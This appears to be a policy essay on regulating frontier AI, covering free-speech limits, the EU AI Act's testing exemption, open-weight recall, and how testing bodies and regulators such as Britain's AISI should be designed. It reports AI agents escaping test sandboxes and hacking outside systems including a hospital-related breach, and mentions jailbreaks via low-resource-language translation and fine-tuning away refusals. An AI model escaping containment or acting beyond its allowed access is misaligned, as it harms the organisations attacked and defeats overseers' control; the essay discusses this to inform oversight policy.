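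Other rulings favour the developers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. A developer that writes down values for a model and trains the model to follow them seems to make similar choices. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the same would be true if a company left the choices to AI. Users also have a right to receive information, which may protect many of a model's answers regardless of who counts as the speaker.

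Even if courts protect model outputs, governments will still be able to restrict the most dangerous ones. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had accepted for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, something an AI developer would never concede. Even so, a ban on models giving step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, because it targets practical help with killing rather than opinions. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that stopped chatbots from criticising the president.

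Disclosure laws fall between these two. Courts generally let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court found that those parts forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are probably easier to defend, because they concern catastrophic risks rather than political opinions. A rule requiring developers to publish the instructions they give their models on political subjects would be more vulnerable, though it would cover existing documents rather than new statements.

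Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could remove this limit, and trying to remove it would be unwise because a government could abuse control over every chatbot's opinions. Most safety rules can work within the limit. For example, a requirement to keep AI agents disconnected from the internet during hacking tests regulates what a company does and has little to do with what anyone says.

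### Models that officials never see

A law that applies from the day a model goes on sale does not cover internal models like the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. But the companies write both the assessments and the summaries, and state officials have no right to run their own tests.

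The EU will soon test how far its law reaches. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

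Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A hacking test on an unreleased model inside a sandbox seems to fall under that exemption.

The Act defines "testing in real world conditions" as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That describes a planned trial in a hospital better than it describes OpenAI's accident. This weakens a reply the Commission might make, that the exemption does not cover such testing and that an agent loose on the internet is in the real world.

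A better argument for applying the Act before release is that it makes providers of the most powerful models assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. That duty would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. It would apply most clearly to models that the companies also sell in Europe, and least clearly to research models used only inside the company. If the Commission establishes its authority over only the first kind, developers will have a reason to run their riskiest experiments on models they never plan to release.

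The EU could close this gap by amending the Act, for example to end the exemption for tests in which an agent could reach outside computers. Enforcement would still be difficult. The Commission can fine a company or restrict its European sales, but it has no right to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without American consent.

Regulators also cannot ask about a model they don't know exists. Laws can make secrecy harder by protecting whistleblowers, placing assessors inside companies and requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs. If the secret project is in another country, these measures would depend on that country's cooperation. A treaty with inspections could help, but a government determined to hide a model might refuse to sign it or might cheat.

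### Weights that nobody can recall

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers lost access because they had been using the model over the internet. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). No government could do the same to an open-weight model, which runs on its users' own computers.

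Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded an open-weight model before officials discover that it can take over hospital networks. The Commission orders the developer to recall it, Hugging Face deletes its copy, and 99% of those who downloaded it delete theirs. The other 500 copies still work, and any of their owners can upload the model again. Releasing a corrected version would not protect anyone from those copies, because a criminal would keep the old one. Training the model to refuse harmful requests before release offers only limited protection, because users can remove the refusals with a little further training.

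Strict control of closed models can make this problem worse. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes, especially when they are open. A company that lost Fable 5 overnight might reasonably prefer a model that no government can switch off. Leicht also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the Trump administration reconsider.

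No law or treaty can restore control over model weights that are already public. A law can still require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad enough. But it would bind only developers within the legislature's jurisdiction. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so a rule would need China's agreement to make a real difference.

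Such a rule would also have drawbacks. Open weights let independent researchers study a model without asking its developer. They also let the small state's hospitals keep using a model whatever Washington decides, and after the events of June and September its government has good reason to want that. A ban on publishing any powerful model would sacrifice these benefits to prevent harm from a few models, so a rule based on test results would be better than one based on size.

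A government that finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model has only a few months to prepare before open models have the same ability. It may have no power over a company that publishes an open model's weights, but it can order its own hospitals to fix their software before then.

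## Whether one body can protect, advise and convene

Governments usually learn that an unreleased model is dangerous because its developer gave government testers access to it. If those testers could also fine the developer or ban the model, the developer might show them less.

An adviser needs companies to be candid with it. If an engineer notices that an AI agent has sent a few messages to a computer outside its sandbox, the engineer should be able to ring the public testers that afternoon, before anyone knows whether it matters. But if the same body also protects the public, it must be ready to use what it learns against the company, so the company's lawyers will want to approve every word first. The body would also find it hard to convene companies if it had recently fined one of them, because a convener has to seem fair to everyone in the room.

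Besides candour and fairness, there are two other reasons to keep the roles apart. An agency with several aims can trade one off against another in private, so that nobody outside knows how much safety it gave up. An agency that approved a model also has a reason to play down later evidence that the model is dangerous.

The reply is that a body that can only advise cannot protect anyone. If AISI finds that a model can disable hospitals, the developer can disagree and release it anyway. Developers may also still withhold information from a body that cannot punish them. OpenAI waited four weeks after documenting the Medicare breach before it told Australia, and Australia has no AI regulator, so fear of one cannot explain the delay. AISI lost access to new models for 17 days even though it had never fined anybody.

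### Nuclear power and aviation

The United States has tried both arrangements with nuclear power. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s few people outside the industry trusted the commission to do both. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in a 1974 law. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while a separate agency took over research and promotion.

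After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the inquiry that President Carter appointed found that some of the old commission's promotional philosophy remained in the new regulator after the split. This is not very surprising, since the regulator had inherited the commission's staff.

Later critics complained instead that the safety regulator was too cautious. Such a regulator has a reason to be, because people blame it for accidents but seldom for power stations that nobody built. In 2024 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. An AI regulator whose only aim is safety might similarly undervalue a model that helps doctors find diseases earlier. Legislators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how much weight the benefits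 should get.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was similarly responsible, from 1958, for both promoting civil aviation and making it safe. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. Three months earlier an FAA office had suggested that the agency re-examine the airline's fitness to fly. That October Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and removed most of the language about promotion from its mandate.

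Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners nevertheless crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and a congressional investigation found the agency's oversight grossly insufficient. The FAA no longer had a duty to promote Boeing's business, but it still relied on Boeing's engineers. The EU AI Office has no duty to promote OpenAI, but its 36 evaluators could become just as dependent on what the company tells them about its models.

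Aviation has had more success with separate investigators. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to conclude that its own mistake was the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the transport department, and a 1974 law made it fully independent. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but cannot order them. Lawyers may not use its accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate.

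This independence can delay safety measures. A fuel tank exploded on a TWA jumbo jet off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. In December the board recommended keeping explosive vapour out of fuel tanks, but the FAA did not require airlines to fit equipment to do this until 2008. A regulator might have acted sooner on its own conclusion, but it might never have reached that conclusion.

The best evidence about how candid people are with a regulator comes from near misses in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. The FAA then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that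 could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names, and a pilot who reports a violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. Pilots and others in aviation have since sent in more than two million reports.

AI developers are in much the same position as United Airlines in 1974, because each knows about its own escaped agents and has little reason to tell its rivals. NASA's scheme suggests that they would report more to a body that could not punish them. But the FAA could still punish pilots who stayed silent, and without that threat pilots would have gained much less by reporting.

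### What the new names changed

In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Segun and colleagues treat AI security as a narrower term than AI safety, covering the protection of models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference and the use of AI for cyber-defence. Safety also covers unintended harm.

When the British government renamed AISI in February, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The technical work changed less than the name, since AISI went on testing for dangerous capabilities and later started the Alignment Project, which is about safety in the broadest sense. But in the same announcement, the government said it would work with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI in public services.

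The American change went further. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the industry's main contact in government and took on the job of assessing foreign AI systems. That September it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance. Although the tests may well have been sound, Chinese officials had good reason to distrust them, so CAISI would be a poor choice to run tests that both countries must accept.

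Britain also hopes to profit from AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the network of firms and think tanks around AISI has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks that AI assurance, which means checking other people's systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This commercial interest is less worrying than the Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for reactors, because customers will pay for a test only while they trust it. Still, an institute helping British testing firms find customers would be reluctant to announce that one of them had missed a dangerous flaw.

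British ministers also promote AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office, where AISI sits, and the business department. In July he told MPs that one of his first acts in the job was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He also said that the government's "AI growth zones" had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. In October he told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control its risks.

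One minister can reasonably hold both views, because someone in government must weigh growth against risk and answer to Parliament for the result. The problem with the Atomic Energy Commission was that its officials made that trade-off before anyone else saw the evidence. AISI should therefore report the risk as it finds it and leave the trade-off to ministers.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

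A *statutory footing* would mean that an act of Parliament established AISI, set out its tasks and protected its independence. At present ministers can move or rename the institute at will, and have done both. Legal powers are separate, since a body can be independent by law and still have no right to demand anything from a company.

The government elected in 2024 promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and to impose binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful models. It said the statutory footing would strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By December 2026 neither promise had become law.

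Pressure to act grew after the Hugging Face hack. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. Ten days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

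The government's answer in October was mainly about defence. It would use frontier models to look for flaws in its own systems. Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than a thousand, according to the Cabinet Office. Narayan said a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Ministers would also consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

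That bill would not be well suited to a duty on developers. It sets rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These organisations are mostly the victims of an escaped agent, whereas the developer is more likely to know where the agent came from. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks added that a reporting rule achieves little unless companies also monitor their agents, because they cannot report an incident they have not noticed.

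In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than the government. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI but said that it "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagree about a danger. It identified ten gaps in British law, including no power to halt a deployment and no controls on models that companies use internally.

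AISI does not have to fill all these gaps itself. Ministers and Parliament should define what risk is acceptable, as the committee accepted. Whistleblowers need protection that a court will enforce. Testers need access to models, but someone else could hold the power to stop a release.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by people from industry, universities and civil society, had made the case for this kind of division two years earlier. It recommended making AISI independent by law but warned that AISI would lose its position as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on the use of patients' information in England, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data protection law. The paper also cited Britain's Centre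 for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because it was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result.

The paper's argument about trust is a good reason not to let AISI impose fines, but a poor reason to deny it a legal right to test models, because a test does not punish anyone. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, and AISI most needs to examine those that don't. The right would have limits, since the US government could still forbid an American company to comply.

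Giving AISI more work may be more dangerous than giving it more power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set requirements for testing firms and to study how to identify and trace AI agents, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff. On 30 November Andy Burnham gave it several more tasks. AISI will offer companies independent evaluations, share its expertise with other countries and publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It also advises the prime minister, who will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

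AISI would therefore help to write the standards, test companies against them and brief the man trying to persuade other governments to accept them. If it could also fine American companies for failing those tests, the American government would have an easy excuse to treat the proposed standards as disguised British regulation.

### Three designs

Britain could give AISI all the powers, create a regulator that works separately from it, or keep AISI as an expert body that must refer serious dangers to a regulator.

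| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body that tests, advises and enforces | It can act on a finding the same day, and the country needs only one team of experts | Companies tell it less, and it has to judge its own mistakes |
| Separate bodies with no duty to share | Companies can speak freely to the adviser, and outsiders can see when the two bodies disagree | Both compete for the same few experts, and the regulator may hear of a danger too late |
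| An expert body that must refer serious dangers to a regulator | It keeps much of the candour, and a company that ignores a warning faces a penalty | People will dispute what counts as serious, and the regulator still needs some experts |

The EU AI Office comes closest to being a single body that can protect, advise and convene. From September 2024 it brought companies, academics and campaigners together to help draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it now enforces the law behind that code. One advantage is that the officials who enforce the rules know why each one is there. But Meta refused to sign the code and still has to deal with the same office. Companies may be more guarded the next time the office invites them to help write rules.

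Under the single body, the company might not report the stray messages the engineer noticed until its lawyers were sure that the report would not start an investigation. Under fully separate bodies, the engineer might tell the adviser at once. But if the company then ignored the adviser's suggestions, the regulator might learn of the problem only after the agent had broken into a hospital.

Under the referral design, the company could report in confidence within ten days and avoid a penalty for an honest mistake, as pilots do. AISI could remove the company's name and warn other developers the same week. But it would have to tell the regulator if the agent had caused damage, people were in immediate danger or the company refused to fix the fault. A company that hid the incident would lose its protection.

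This seems the best design for Britain. Parliament would have to define the cases for referral narrowly, because if AISI passed on everything, companies would treat it as the regulator. The regulator would also need a few experts of its own, or it would repeat AISI's opinion. After a serious accident, someone outside both bodies should investigate, since AISI might have missed the fault and the regulator might have ignored a warning. Ministers can do the convening, with AISI supplying evidence.

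Separation is harder to guarantee in the United States. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposed a new agency, preferably with five members and some independence from the president. But he noted that the Supreme Court had recently rejected nearly all independent agencies, apart from the Federal Reserve. He suggested that a president might publicly promise to remove commissioners only for good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. If the president can dismiss the heads of both the testing body and the regulator, making them separate agencies achieves much less.

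American companies and officials might prefer something like FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. FINRA is a private body, funded by stockbrokers, that writes their rules and fines those who break them. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator that approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A body like FINRA could pay experts well, but without a public regulator above it, the companies would be supervising themselves.

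### Must a state acquire the means to protect people?

Britain can choose among these designs because it has the experts to staff them. Most governments do not, which raises the question of whether a duty to protect people includes a duty to develop the ability to do so.

A state takes on the duty to protect people when it forbids them to deal with attackers themselves. If it could have learned about a serious danger and chose not to, its ignorance is part of its failure to protect them, because otherwise a government could escape its duty by dismissing every official who understood AI. Similarly, a lifeguard who could have learned to swim before taking the job cannot use his inability as an excuse when someone drowns.

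A state's duty to protect its citizens is limited by its resources. Suppose the small state with half a million people has £3 million a year to spend. It could hire five testers and rent computers for them, but developers would have little reason to show them an unreleased model. The same money could replace the hospitals' oldest software and pay two or three people to follow other countries' findings. The second plan would protect patients better, so the duty to protect them would be a reason not to build a testing laboratory.

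Relying on foreign tests costs little, and Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise should make it easier. But foreign testers look for the dangers that worry their own governments, usually in their own languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found that translating harmful requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, got round GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the same requests in English. Developers have had three years to improve on this, but somebody has to check whether they have, and testers in London may not think to include languages such as Zulu.

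States can pool such checks. Segun and colleagues, who are mostly based in Africa, propose a five-point plan that includes an African AI Safety Institute. The other four points are an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, a yearly African Union forum, and policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable people first. A shared institute would give developers one body to deal with instead of more than fifty. It would also have a better chance of getting early access because it would represent a market of well over a billion people.

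Pooling is slow, though. African governments adopted a treaty to create a shared medicines agency in 2019, and the agency did not appoint its first director-general until 2025. Frontier AI would change a great deal in that time. Many African countries already have teams that respond to computer security incidents, so a network of them could start sharing warnings about AI agents long before a shared institute opened.

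Another problem is that a shared institute's member governments may themselves be a source of the danger. Segun and colleagues report that activists fear the authorities in Zimbabwe and Uganda will use facial recognition against critics. An institute that needed every government's permission to publish would probably say little about this, so its founders should let it publish without that permission.

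Every state can control how people use AI within its borders, even if it cannot test the models. It can require hospitals to keep records of what an AI system does, limit what the system can change without a person's approval, and make suppliers report faults. It can also require hospitals to plan for working without the system. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the American government's intervention in June took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days. A hospital that depended on either model would have needed such a plan, however safe the model was.
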